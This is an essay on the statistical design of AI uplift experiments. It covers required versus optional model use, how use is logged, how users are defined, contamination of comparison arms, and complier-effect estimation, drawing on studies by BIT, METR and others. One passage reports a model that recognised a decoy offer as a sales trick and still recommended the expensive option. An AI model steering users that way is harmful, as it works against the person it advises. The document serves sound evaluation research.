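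The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compared optional with required use of an AI chat. In the online experiment, 3,793 British and American adults answered questions designed to trigger common errors of judgement. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with an optional chat, with a required chat, or with a required chat that prompted them to reflect instead of giving answers. The report's summary describes the required chat as advice shown by default, but according to its account of the method, people had to send at least one message before they could answer.

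| | No AI | Optional | Required | Required, reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive participants who finished | 94% | 83% | 70% | 65% |
| Median time to finish | 5 min 59 s | 7 min 20 s | 9 min 49 s | 9 min 48 s |
| Had used AI before, among those analysed | 42% | 44% | 47% | 50% |

Requiring people to interact with a model that gave answers often changed their choices more than making the interaction optional did. One question described a taxi driver who picks the more reliable of two routes. Some participants read that the trip went well, and others read that the passenger missed a flight. Without AI, reading about the missed flight made participants 32 percentage points more likely to choose the less reliable route next time. This effect was about 26 points when interaction was optional and 10 points when it was required.

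On another question, required contact with the AI made people's judgement worse. Adding a clearly inferior subscription to a list of magazine offers lowered the share who chose the cheapest offer by about 10 percentage points without AI and by about 30 with required contact. The model could identify the inferior offer as a trick to sell the expensive one and still recommend the expensive one.

The requirement probably also led some people to drop out. The model took up to ten seconds to reply, and almost a third of those who had to use it did not finish. People who had used AI before made up a larger share of those who remained, so the requirement may have lost some of the reluctant people it was meant to get to use the model. BIT calculated how far the dropouts could have distorted the results and found that, in the worst case, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

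Required use can therefore cause people who would not have used the model to drop out. Someone like Bruno, who would ignore an optional chat window and still hand in a reply, may close the page instead, leaving the researcher without a score.

### A set procedure

A set procedure controls how people use the model as well as whether they do. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested one with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, who worked in 194 pairs. The researchers work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot, the assistant used in the experiment. Each pair had half an hour to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. Half the pairs used Copilot however they liked. The others had to discuss the plan on a Microsoft Teams call and have Copilot draft it from the transcript.

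Pairs assigned to the procedure scored 10.68 out of 22 on average, against 15.63 for pairs who worked as they liked. Only 71 of the 97 procedure pairs produced a document, compared with 93 of the 97 other pairs. Farach and colleagues estimated that the procedure pairs would still be 3.3 points behind under the assumption about missing documents most favourable to those pairs.

All the pairs with a free choice worked in the morning and all the procedure pairs in the afternoon, which is a serious flaw. Tiredness alone probably cannot explain the gap, which is about three times the largest time-of-day effects that psychologists have documented, but the sessions may have differed in other ways. An AI model also graded the documents and tended to score longer ones higher. Document length accounted for about a third of the gap.

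Only 37 of the 165 participants whose behaviour the researchers could classify met and used Copilot together as instructed. Another 51 met but used it separately, and 77 could not meet. Among the pairs that produced a document, those who never met scored about as well as those who followed the steps (12.3 and 12.5). These groups were not randomly assigned, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that lost time caused much of the harm.

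Every pair had Copilot, so the experiment cannot show whether AI helped or harmed. It compares one required way of using Copilot with people's own way, and the result includes the failed calls. A researcher who wants to know what skilled use can achieve should pilot a procedure before requiring it.

Later that day the same employees wrote individual documents after one of two kinds of training. The morning group learned Copilot's features, and the afternoon group learned to treat it as a partner in thinking. The morning group averaged 17.3 out of 20 and the afternoon group 18.1, a difference that chance could explain. But 68% of the documents earned full marks, so better training had little room to raise scores. Researchers who compare ways of using a model need a task hard enough to reveal differences between them.

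### When required use lowers performance

A study can set a minimum amount of use, such as five messages or twenty minutes with the model, instead of prescribing steps. This raises use among people who would otherwise fall short and changes little for everyone else. Some participants will type anything just to meet the minimum, and the requirement makes the study least realistic for those who had a good reason to avoid the model.

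Time spent with the model also reduces the time left for other resources. Suppose a participant has an hour and gains one point for each minute with a good manual, but only 0.6 points for each minute with the model. A rule requiring 20 minutes with the model would lower that person's score by 8 points. If the model were worth 1.5 points a minute and the participant had underrated it, the same rule would raise the score by 10. The effect of required use therefore depends on whether participants who ignore the model have judged its value correctly.

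People replace other sources with the model even when using it is optional. In OpenAI's study, both experts and students visited fewer web pages per question when they had GPT-4. This does no harm if the model's answers are as good as the pages they replace. People who choose freely can return to the web after a poor answer, but a strict minimum amount of model use makes that harder.

It is therefore risky to treat required use as the upper limit of what a model could add, because a determined attacker would drop the model whenever another source was better. Training people and then letting them choose their sources may produce higher measured uplift than forcing untrained people to use the model. Researchers who want a requirement can keep it light, for example by having participants ask the model one question at the start of each stage and then work as they wish.

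### Recruiting people who already use AI

Recruiting only people who already use AI should make participants use the model more and use it better, without adding rules to the task. The screening has to happen before randomisation and apply to both arms, because otherwise the difference between the arms would partly reflect who was recruited.

When a study recruits only experienced AI users, its result applies only to people like them. The result may suit a threat model in which the attacker is an experienced user, but it is weak evidence of what a release would do for the wider public. In the comparison arm, people who rely on AI every day may be out of practice at searching without it, so taking it away could lower their scores and make the model look more useful than it would be to someone with good search habits. They may also be more tempted to use AI secretly.

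Experience with chatbots may not make someone skilled at the task being tested. About half the students in OpenAI's study used language models every day outside the experiment, while very few of the experts did. Earlier experience had no detectable effect on accuracy, though the groups were too small to rule one out. A less restrictive option is to recruit people with any level of experience, record that level beforehand and balance it across the arms. The researcher can then estimate uplift for everyone and, if there are enough experienced users, for them separately.

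### A three-arm design

Researchers who want to measure both the effect of access and what better use could add can randomise people to three arms: no AI, free use, and trained or required use. Comparing each pair of arms addresses a different question. The table shows these comparisons for the earlier invented example, in which training led everyone to use the model.

| Comparison | What it identifies | Difference in the example |
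|---|---|---|
| Free use minus no AI | The effect of access | 6 points |
| Trained use minus no AI | The effect of access and training together | 16 points |
| Trained use minus free use | What training adds for people with access | 10 points |

The 16-point difference equals the effect of skilled use only if everyone in the trained arm uses the model to the stated standard and the lesson teaches nothing else useful. If some participants in that arm ignore the model, the comparison still gives the combined effect of offering access and training, as long as the researcher analyzes all participants in the arms they were assigned to. Participants who used AI in the arm without it would distort both comparisons with that arm, but not the comparison between trained and free use.

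A third arm that requires use, instead of offering training, tests directly whether participants underuse a model. In the example, its average gain is 9 points, 3 more than under free use. A positive difference means that people left to themselves used the model too little, or at least that the requirement improved their results. A negative difference would suggest that many had good reason not to use it, or that the requirement hindered them.

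If the third arm requires use of the model, researchers can still follow the advice to train everyone before randomisation. All participants can take the same lesson and then learn whether they will have no AI, optional AI or required AI. If the third arm tests the training itself, the lessons have to follow randomisation. The other two arms can take a lesson of the same length that covers the same biology but leaves out how to use a model, so that any subject knowledge picked up from the lessons reaches all three arms equally. Because participants have already been assigned to an arm, the researcher should keep them unaware of whether they will have the model until the lessons are over.

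The number of people needed in the third arm depends on the size of the difference it has to detect. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting each difference with the usual 5% test. A 6-point difference takes about 175 people in each arm, so a two-arm study of access needs 350 people and three equal arms need 525. The trained arm can be much smaller because its expected effect is larger. With 175 people in each of the other arms, about 39 trained participants are enough to detect the 10-point gain over free use, for a total of 389. Detecting the 3-point gain from required use would take about 700 people in each of the two AI arms.

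Making three comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive, so the researcher should name the main comparison in advance. For new claims about AI, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold, 0.5% instead of 5%, which would require about 70% more participants.

Few uplift studies are that large. The median sample in the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed was 110 people. Splitting that many people into three arms instead of two reduces each arm from 55 people to about 37 and raises the smallest difference that the study can reliably detect from about 11 points to about 13. With so few people, a researcher is usually better off with two arms that fit the decision. For a decision about practised attackers, the researcher could train everyone and then compare optional use with no AI.

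## Recording use and deciding who counts as a user

To interpret a small difference between the arms, researchers need to know how many people in the AI arm used the model and whether anyone in the comparison arm used AI. They therefore need a record of use in both arms and a rule for deciding from that record who counts as a user.

### What a record of use contains

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
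|---|---|---|
| Any use | Whether a participant sent at least one message | Whether the message concerned the task |
| Prompts | How many messages a participant sent | How good the messages were |
| Tokens | How much text the participant and the model exchanged | Whether the participant read it |
| Active days | How a participant spread their use over a long study | How much they did on each day |
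| Share of tasks | How many of the tasks a participant used the model for | Whether those were the tasks where help mattered |
| Features used | Whether a participant uploaded pictures, ran code and so on | Whether the feature helped |
| Answers adopted | How much of the model's output went into the finished work | Ideas taken without copying, and time lost on rejected answers |

A participant can get more help from one good prompt than from a hundred poor ones. In the Argentine office-work experiment, one participant could have pasted in the whole report, asked what was going wrong in the business and received most of a good reply. Another could have sent a hundred messages polishing the wording of a reply that missed the problem. Counting prompts would make the second participant look like by far the heavier user.

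Token counts have a similar weakness, because one long pasted document can add more tokens than an hour of careful questions. They are an even poorer measure of a participant's effort when the model works as an agent, carrying out many steps after a single instruction.

Counting adopted answers measures the model's influence on the work more closely, but it leaves out the time participants spend on answers they reject. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which software developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. A count of adopted answers would record no use during the hour or more that one developer spent trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all of the code and doing the work unaided.

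Each method of recording use can miss some of it. The log of an account supplied by the researcher covers only that account, so it misses any use of a chatbot on the participant's phone. A screen recording also captures other accounts used on the same computer, but not use on the phone. Participants can report use on any device if they remember it and are willing to admit it.

Detailed records take a lot of work. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, or 29% of the hours their developers worked, in steps of about ten seconds. They then excluded recordings that were partly broken, showed cheating or did not match the developer's own account of the time spent, and analysed 74 of the original 128. A sensible compromise is to log everybody automatically and study a random sample of sessions closely.

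*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends logging when participants start and finish each task, how long they are active or idle, and how often they query the AI and revise their work. Most of this logging applies to both arms, because access to AI may change how hard people try. Participants should know about the logging when they consent.

### Definitions of a user

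To estimate the effect among compliers, a researcher usually has to sort participants into users and non-users. The definition of a user might require any use at all, a minimum amount of use, or use on a certain share of the tasks. The table applies one definition of each kind to four invented participants in a study with ten tasks.

| Participant | Prompts | Tasks with AI | Any use | At least 10 prompts | Over 80% of tasks |
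|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types "hello" and closes the window | 1 | 1 | User | Non-user | Non-user |
| Solves the hardest task with one good question | 1 | 1 | User | Non-user | Non-user |
| Works through the five hardest tasks with the model | 60 | 5 | User | User | Non-user |
| Asks one question per task and ignores the answers | 10 | 10 | User | User | User |

The any-use definition counts a participant who only typed "hello" as a user. A minimum of ten prompts excludes that participant, but it also excludes one who solved the hardest task by asking a single question. The 80% rule excludes both and counts only a participant who ignored every answer the model gave.

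Counting anyone who used the model at all as a user is often the safest choice for estimating the complier effect, because the non-users then got no help from the model. A higher threshold labels some people who benefited as non-users, which can make the estimate too large. Requiring a minimum amount of use is more useful for describing how many people used the model seriously. Requiring use on a certain share of tasks suits studies of regular work, where people do many similar tasks and the question is whether the model has become part of their routine.

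The definition of a user must also specify the period in which use counts. In the Argentina experiment, more people tried the assistant during the tutorial than used it during the task, so combining the two periods would have overstated the number of users during the task.

Guideline 13 of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* deals with all this under the heading of compliance. Its recommendations are:

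- Track use objectively, through restrictions on access to the model's programming interface, browser extensions, activity logs or screen recordings.
- Define compliance in terms that the record can settle. The example given is using the assigned AI tool for more than 80% of tasks.
- Track partial compliance continuously.
- Make the intention-to-treat effect the primary analysis and use the complier effect as a sensitivity check, meaning a second calculation that tests how far the conclusion depends on the method.
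- Assess whether non-compliance differs between the arms.

The guideline gives two reasons. When people do not receive their assigned treatment, the researcher cannot be sure what caused the result, and contamination is likely in online studies.

This is good general advice, but the 80% figure is only an illustration, and the guideline gives no evidence that it works better than 50% or 95%. In a study with one task, any use meets the threshold. The word "compliance" fits better when a study requires participants to use the model, because someone who ignores it has broken the rules. When participants are free to choose, the instructions allow non-use, so the researcher should record it without treating it as a violation.

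A study of access should report the intention-to-treat effect first, but a study designed to measure the effect of use need not.

### Fixing the definition before seeing the results

A researcher who has seen the scores can choose the definition of a user that gives the preferred answer. With 55 people in the AI arm, a few strong performers who each sent about a dozen messages could count as users under a ten-message rule but not under a fifteen-message rule, which would noticeably change the estimated benefit among users. Either rule would sound reasonable in a report, whether it was chosen by a team hoping to show a large benefit or a developer hoping to show little risk. Even an honest researcher may find the rule that produced the expected result more convincing.

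The remedy is to register the definition publicly before collecting data, and to report any later change with the reason for it. The registered plan should state:

- which measure counts, over which period and with what threshold
- which accounts and devices the record covers
- what happens when a log is missing, or when a log and a participant's own report disagree

A pilot can show what typical use looks like, which gives researchers a basis for setting the threshold. If an unforeseen problem arises in the main study, such as a software fault that recorded each message twice, the researcher can still fix the definition fairly by using only the logs, before anyone links them to scores. For rule violations, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers write down examples in advance and use blinded review. In a dispute over whether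 someone used AI, the reviewer should at least not know that person's score.

Researchers can also register one or two alternative definitions of a user and report the results under each, so that readers can see whether the conclusion changes when, for example, a user must have sent ten messages rather than one.

### Keeping AI out of the comparison arm

Researchers often track AI use closely in the AI arm but only tell the comparison arm not to use AI. A comparison-arm participant who uses AI anyway distorts the result as much as an AI-arm participant who doesn't use it, and is harder to find because the researcher did not supply the account.

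The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed distinguished contamination from spillover, in which the effects of AI reach people indirectly. For example, someone in the AI arm might tell a colleague in the comparison arm how the model solved a problem. The colleague then benefits without using a chatbot, and logs of AI use won't show it. The experts suggested keeping the arms apart by scheduling them at different times or recruiting people who are unlikely to meet. The risk of spillover is greater in studies that last for weeks and in places such as classrooms and laboratories, where people share what they learn.

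The experts suggested preventing contamination directly by blocking AI sites on the network or handing out restricted laptops. Blocking works best in a supervised room without phones. At home, it mostly stops people who would have used AI out of habit, since anyone determined to cheat can use another device.

Search engines complicate any ban on AI, because many now include it. Becker and colleagues left search engines available when they barred their developers from using generative AI. That is reasonable for measuring what a model adds to the internet as it is now, but a researcher who wants to measure what it adds to an internet without AI also has to block AI summaries in search results. Researchers should tell participants whether they may read these summaries, since participants may not think of that as using AI.

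Monitoring can catch some of the people whom blocking does not stop. The experts also proposed an amnesty, a period after the study in which participants can admit breaking the rules without penalty. An amnesty costs little and can reveal rule-breaking on any device, but it works only if participants believe they won't be penalized. The researcher should promise this in writing at the start and ask about rule-breaking after participants know that their pay is safe. Some of the experts would exclude the data of participants who confessed or were caught. Excluding them can make the arms less comparable, so the researcher should first record how many there were and keep their results.

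Researchers who want participants to try as hard as a determined attacker may offer a bonus for success, but Paskov and colleagues note that strong incentives can also encourage the comparison arm to cheat. If a participant earns $100 for finishing a task, and secretly using AI would raise the chance of finishing from 20% to 40%, cheating is worth $20 on average. Doubling the bonus to get more effort would raise that to $40.

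A flat fee removes that reward but weakens the motivation the bonus was meant to create. Cancelling the bonus of anyone caught using AI keeps the motivation but makes people less willing to confess. A researcher could combine the two by cancelling the bonus only for people caught after declining the amnesty, and paying the average bonus in each arm to those in it who confess. Several of the experts preferred giving people incentives to follow the rules over relying on detection alone.

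### An essay experiment with several records of use

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, recorded AI use through supervision, logs and participants' own reports. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They then took a short test. About a week later, nearly all returned to take another test and write another essay, this time with no AI or other resources in either arm.

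The experiment randomly assigned each student to a room where AI was either allowed or forbidden. In the AI arm, each computer had a ChatGPT account open in a browser tab, and students could also use any other AI tool. In the comparison arm, computers had Google open instead. Staff asked everyone to put their phones away, and two supervisors in each room noted rule-breaking on a seating chart. Software also captured the essay page at intervals to detect large blocks of text that appeared suddenly.

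Contractor and Reyes defined a user as a student whose supplied ChatGPT account contained at least one prompt. The table shows the main records. Figures for the AI arm are the comparison arm's average plus the estimated effect of access.

| Record | Comparison arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Used the supplied account | 1% | 68% |
| Reported using any AI | 2% | 62% |
| Average prompts per student | 0 | 3.9 |
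| Essay text that a detector flagged as AI-written | 13% | 25% |
| Broke the rules on the first test | 5% | 18% |

Access raised scores on the first test by 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations), from 56.3% correct. The gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1 point to about 13. A week later, the students who had been allowed AI were still 5.1 points ahead. Contractor and Reyes estimate the gains among compliers at 10.0 points on the first test and 7.5 on the later one. Overall essay quality hardly changed while students had AI, but the essays the AI group wrote without it a week later scored higher for writing style and relevance to the question. An earlier version of the paper, from March 2026, reports slightly different figures for the same experiment, so reviewers should not count the two versions as separate evidence.

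The survey alone would have undercounted AI users. Fewer students reported using AI than the logs show, perhaps because the question came a week later or because some were reluctant to admit it. Students also seem to have under-reported having AI draft or edit text.

The one-prompt definition counts some people who never used the model for the task. Contractor and Reyes used a language model to classify the conversations, and about 11% of users had only talked to ChatGPT about something else. Another 49% had it explain things or comment on their work, 32% had it do the work for them, and 8% did both. The detector flagged 54% of the text from students who had AI do at least some of the work, compared with 21% from those who used it as a tutor. Yet the tutored students had larger test gains (0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.33). The students chose how to use AI, so these gains may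 partly reflect differences between the students, but counting copied text would have missed much of the use associated with learning.

The 1% figure is weak evidence that nobody in the comparison arm cheated. Researchers supplied the AI arm's accounts, so the logs would miss a comparison student who used a personal account. Supervision and the survey are better evidence, and both suggest little use. But the detector flagged 13% of the comparison arm's text in the first session and only 4% in the second, when students had no resources. Contractor and Reyes suggest that secret AI use, false alarms and students whose style resembles a chatbot's may all have contributed. False alarms and style should have affected both sessions, though, so some AI-written text probably reached the comparison essays, possibly through web searches.

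Rule-breaking on the first test shows why one method of detection isn't enough. Supervisors caught three comparison students, and two others confessed. The numbers are tiny, but if each method had found most of the offenders, some students would have appeared on both lists. The AI arm had more rule-breaking, and Contractor and Reyes calculate that it could account for up to about a third of the gain on that test. Students earned a lottery ticket for each correct answer, which encouraged them to learn but also rewarded them for looking up answers.

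About 6% of the students shared information between the two sessions, so there was some spillover. Separate rooms could prevent such sharing during the experiment but not during the week that followed.

### METR's 2025 experiment with software developers

Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, randomised tasks instead of people. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in open-source software projects they knew well. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The tasks took about two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

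When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it would not help. In this design, labels such as "complier" and "never-user" apply to tasks rather than to developers, because the same developer might ask AI for help with an unfamiliar test and ignore it when changing code they had maintained for years.

Becker and colleagues recorded AI use through screen recordings, Cursor's statistics on suggested and accepted code, and the developers' notes and interviews. In the labelled recordings, developers used AI on about 84% of the tasks where they were allowed to. The researchers found three cases of cheating in 54 recordings. Hourly pay probably discouraged cheating, since developers gained nothing by using AI to finish a task faster when it was forbidden.

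Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They were using early-2025 tools, mainly Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on large projects they already knew thoroughly, so the result provides little evidence about how AI affects developers now.

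The records of use help rule out the explanation that developers ignored AI when it was allowed or secretly used it when it was forbidden. Doing either on many tasks would have made the two sets of tasks look more alike, which would have shrunk the difference between them but not turned a speedup into a slowdown. Overuse is a more plausible explanation. Several developers said that being in the experiment sometimes led them to use AI when it was unproductive, although those who reported using it normally seemed to slow down too.

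### When people avoid working without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks. By then many developers relied on agents that could write and test code with little supervision, and the main problem had shifted from cheating to developers avoiding the comparison condition altogether.

METR (2026) reports that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

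Withholding tasks from an experiment can distort its estimate. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, an average of 30%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks on which AI helps most, the average saving on the remaining seven is about 17%. Randomisation can't correct this, because the developer withholds the tasks before the rest are randomly assigned. The experiment still gives a fair estimate for the tasks it includes, but those tasks are no longer typical of the developer's work.

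Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of them. Because this happened after assignment, it damages the comparison between tasks with and without AI. If the abandoned tasks were mostly the slow ones, work without AI would look faster than it was, and AI would appear to save less time than it did. Developers also often worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken.

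| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 experiment | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Newly recruited developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR calls the new data an unreliable signal and thinks the estimates probably understate how much AI helped. That is likely, but it assumes developers knew which tasks AI would speed up most. They held back tasks where they expected a large benefit, yet in the first experiment they had believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Better tools may have made their expectations more accurate, but the experiment cannot confirm this without the missing tasks.

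METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade people to accept working without AI. It is also considering giving everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit but make the work less like their own. A third option is to randomly assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but more developers would refuse to take part and the estimate would be less precise.

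Most biology uplift studies use fixed tasks, so participants cannot withhold the ones they would rather do with AI. People can still decline to join, or leave when they learn that they will work without AI. Contractor and Reyes reduced this problem by advertising "a study on learning" without mentioning AI, and about 82% of the students assigned to each arm attended. Researchers who have to mention AI when recruiting can ask people who decline why they did so and how often they use AI. When participants choose their own work, researchers can ask them to list every task before deciding which to submit, and then report how the withheld tasks differed from the submitted ones.

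## Estimating uplift with everyone counted, and among those who use the model

Researchers who know which participants used the model can calculate both the intention-to-treat effect, which counts everyone, and the complier effect, which covers only people who use the model because they have access, from the same trial. They can derive the second from the first with a single division, but this relies on assumptions they can only partly check with the data.

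### An invented trial with 400 people

Suppose a researcher randomly splits 400 people into two equal arms and gives them a task that each person either completes or fails. Nobody in the comparison arm can use AI.

| Group | People | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm, used the model | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| AI arm, did not use it | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| AI arm, everyone | 200 | 68 | 34% |
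| Comparison arm, everyone | 200 | 44 | 22% |

The intention-to-treat effect is the success rate in the AI arm minus the success rate in the comparison arm, here 34% − 22% = 12 percentage points. The researcher doesn't need a record of model use to calculate it.

Estimating the complier effect requires assuming that access made no difference to the 80 people in the AI arm who ignored the model. The AI arm had 24 more successes than the comparison arm, and under this assumption all 24 extra successes came from the 120 people who used the model. The effect among them is therefore 24 ÷ 120, or 20 percentage points. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the share of the AI arm that used the model gives the same answer: 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 points.

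Imbens and Angrist (1994) named this quantity the local average treatment effect, or LATE. It is "local" because it covers only the people whose treatment the assignment changes. Imbens describes the intention-to-treat effect as the effect of assignment on use (60 points here) multiplied by the effect of use on compliers (20 points).

The researcher can also work out how the compliers would have done without AI. Random assignment should put about 80 never-users in the comparison arm too, and about 8 of them should succeed, as in the AI arm. That leaves 44 − 8 = 36 successes for the 120 or so compliers in the comparison arm, a success rate of 30%.

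| | Without AI | With access to AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 22% | 34% | 12 points | 1.55 |
| Compliers | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 1.67 |

The risk ratio is the success rate with access divided by the success rate without. The two ratios are much closer together than the two differences, because the compliers were already more likely to succeed than the average participant. Calculating the compliers' ratio requires first estimating their success rate without access, which is 30% here. Dividing 1.55 by 0.6 would give about 2.6, which doesn't estimate anything useful.

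Dividing also increases the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 21 points for the intention-to-treat effect and from about 6 to 34 points for the complier effect, which also accounts for sampling error in the share of participants who used the model. A trial that is too small to detect a benefit from access will usually also be too small to detect one from use.

### What the division assumes

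Both estimates require random assignment and participants who do not affect one another's results. The complier effect also requires that there be no defiers and that access change results only through use of the model (the exclusion restriction).

Even when assignment is random, dropout can make the two arms no longer comparable. Suppose 40 people in the comparison arm quit when they learn that they won't have AI, and none of them would have succeeded. That leaves 44 successes among 160 people, or 27.5%. The apparent effect of access falls from 12 percentage points to 6.5, and the estimated complier effect falls from 20 points to about 11.

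Imbens calls the exclusion restriction the most critical and typically the most controversial assumption. He suggests judging it separately for people who would never take the treatment and people who would always take it. In his example, doctors receive a letter encouraging them to vaccinate patients against flu. The letter may have little effect on a patient who won't get the vaccine either way. But a doctor who would have vaccinated a patient anyway might respond to the letter by taking other precautions, which could affect the patient's health.

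In an uplift study, never-users in the comparison arm may put in less effort because they feel they got the worse deal, even though they would have ignored the model. Always-users may have access to a better model in the AI arm. Suppose Clara opens a chatbot on her phone when the study forbids it. If she has only a free version there and a much stronger model in the AI arm, access would improve her results even though the study would record her as using AI in both arms.

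Low use makes such violations more serious. If being in the AI arm raises everyone's success rate by 3 points through better morale, the researcher divides those 3 points, along with any other difference between the arms, by the share of the AI arm that used the model. This adds 5 points to the estimated complier effect at 60% use and 20 points at 15% use.

A study can create defiers if the introduction to the model puts people off AI. For example, if the AI arm has to read a page about the model's mistakes, someone who would have used their own chatbot in the comparison arm might decide to work alone. There can be no defiers if nobody in the comparison arm can access AI, because a defier is someone who would use AI in that arm but not in the AI arm.

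Interference occurs when one person's assignment affects another person's result, for example through spillover between the arms. If spillover helps six more people in the comparison arm succeed, that arm's success rate rises to 25%. The intention-to-treat effect then falls to 9 points and the complier effect to 15, even though the model is as useful as before.

In some tasks, participants unavoidably affect one another's results. In the experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people negotiated in groups of three and could use AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate. The study adjusts for non-use by dividing each individual effect by the share of people with access who used the AI for at least one proposal, which was 72.0% for the adviser, 61.7% for the coach and 64.6% for the delegate. But one player's better proposal changes what the other two can get, so a player who ignores the AI may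 still gain or lose from it. The study makes no such adjustment for whole groups, and it is hard to see how one would work, since a group with one user and two non-users is only partly treated.

Researchers can sometimes tell from the data that an assumption has failed. Imbens notes that when the outcome is success or failure, the complier effect cannot exceed 100 points, so the effect of access cannot exceed the share of compliers. Another check, in the invented trial, is whether the compliers' estimated success rate without AI is negative. It would be if the never-users in the AI arm had 50 successes, more than the 44 in the whole comparison arm. Chance could cause a small negative value, but a large one would mean that an assumption is wrong. Passing these checks does not prove that the assumptions hold.

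### Counting light users as non-users

Suppose 60 of the 120 users in the invented trial sent 5 messages each and the other 60 sent 35. Suppose also that the model raised every user's chance of success by 20 points. A researcher who defines a user as someone who sent at least ten messages will count only 60 users, or 30% of the AI arm. Dividing the arm's 12-point average gain by 0.3 gives a complier effect of 40 points, twice the true gain.

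Under the strict definition, the light users' gains are still part of the 12-point difference between the arms, but the division attributes them to the heavy users.

The error also distorts the estimate of how people would do without AI. If half of the light users and half of the heavy users succeeded, the supposed non-users have 38 successes, 30 from the light users and 8 from the people who never used the model. Subtracting these from the comparison arm's 44 successes leaves 6 for the 60 heavy users, which puts their estimated success rate without AI at 10% instead of 30%. The researcher would report that the model multiplied their chance of success by 5, when the correct figure is 1.67.

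*On Recoding Ordered Treatments as Binary Indicators* (2021) attributes the problem to a failure of the exclusion restriction. When a researcher records the amount of treatment only as yes or no, some people's outcomes can change while their recorded treatment stays the same. In one of its examples, from research on prison, if being assigned a harsher judge sends some people to prison and also lengthens the sentences of people who would have gone anyway, a record of "any prison" misses the longer sentences.

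The size of the error depends on how much the light users gained. If they gained 5 points each and the heavy users gained 35, the effect of access would still be 12 points, and the strict definition would put the heavy users' gain at 40 instead of 35. The strict definition would give the right answer if the light users gained nothing, but a researcher would need other evidence to know that.

Counting anyone who uses the model at all as a user avoids the error when nobody in the comparison arm uses AI. When some people there do, the error returns. Someone like Clara might secretly send three messages if assigned to the comparison arm and send thirty if assigned to the AI arm. She would count as a user in both, so the record would show no change in her use.

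A threshold can also make a sound experiment appear flawed. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2026) gives an example in which random assignment is a valid basis for the estimate when the researcher records several levels of treatment, but fails a standard test when the researcher reduces them to two. The same can happen in the invented trial. If 40 of the light users and 20 of the heavy users succeeded, there would be 48 successes among non-users under the ten-message rule, more than in the entire comparison arm. The researcher might then suspect the randomisation, when the actual problem is the definition of a user.

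### Contamination and different amounts of use

When some people in the comparison arm use AI, the researcher divides by the difference in use between the arms:

Complier effect = (success rate in AI arm − success rate in comparison arm) ÷ (share using AI in AI arm − share using AI in comparison arm)

If 20 of the 200 people in the invented comparison arm secretly used AI, then access raised AI use by 60% − 10% = 50 percentage points, and the complier effect is 12 ÷ 0.5 = 24 points. Compliers are now half of the participants, because the 10% who would use AI even without access no longer count as compliers. In Contractor and Reyes's essay experiment, 68% of one arm and 1% of the other used the supplied account. Dividing the 6.7-point gain on the first test by 0.67 gives their complier effect of 10 points.

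The researcher therefore has to measure AI use equally well in both arms, which is difficult when participants in one arm hide it. Cruces and colleagues searched the comparison arm's answers in the office-work experiment in Argentina for signs of AI, such as emojis, bullet points or pieces of a chat. They found direct evidence for 6% of participants and sudden jumps in word count for another 7%. With 84% of the AI arm using the assistant, the divisor is 0.78 if only the direct evidence counts and 0.71 if both do. The smaller divisor makes the complier effect about 10% larger. That range is narrow enough to report both figures.

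Sometimes the record of use is too poor to divide the overall effect by the compliance rate. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, ran an experiment that assigned paper reviewers to different AI-use policies. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that reviewers did not fully follow their policies and that the compliance rates are uncertain. Its results therefore describe the effects of assigning a policy, not the effects of particular kinds of AI use. Limiting the results in this way is right when the compliance rate is little more than a guess.

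Researchers can also avoid classifying people as users or non-users by dividing the uplift by the average amount of use. In the invented trial's AI arm, 60 people sent 5 messages each, 60 sent 35 each and 80 sent none, for an average of 12 messages per person. The comparison arm sent none. Dividing the 12-point uplift by 12 messages gives one point per message.

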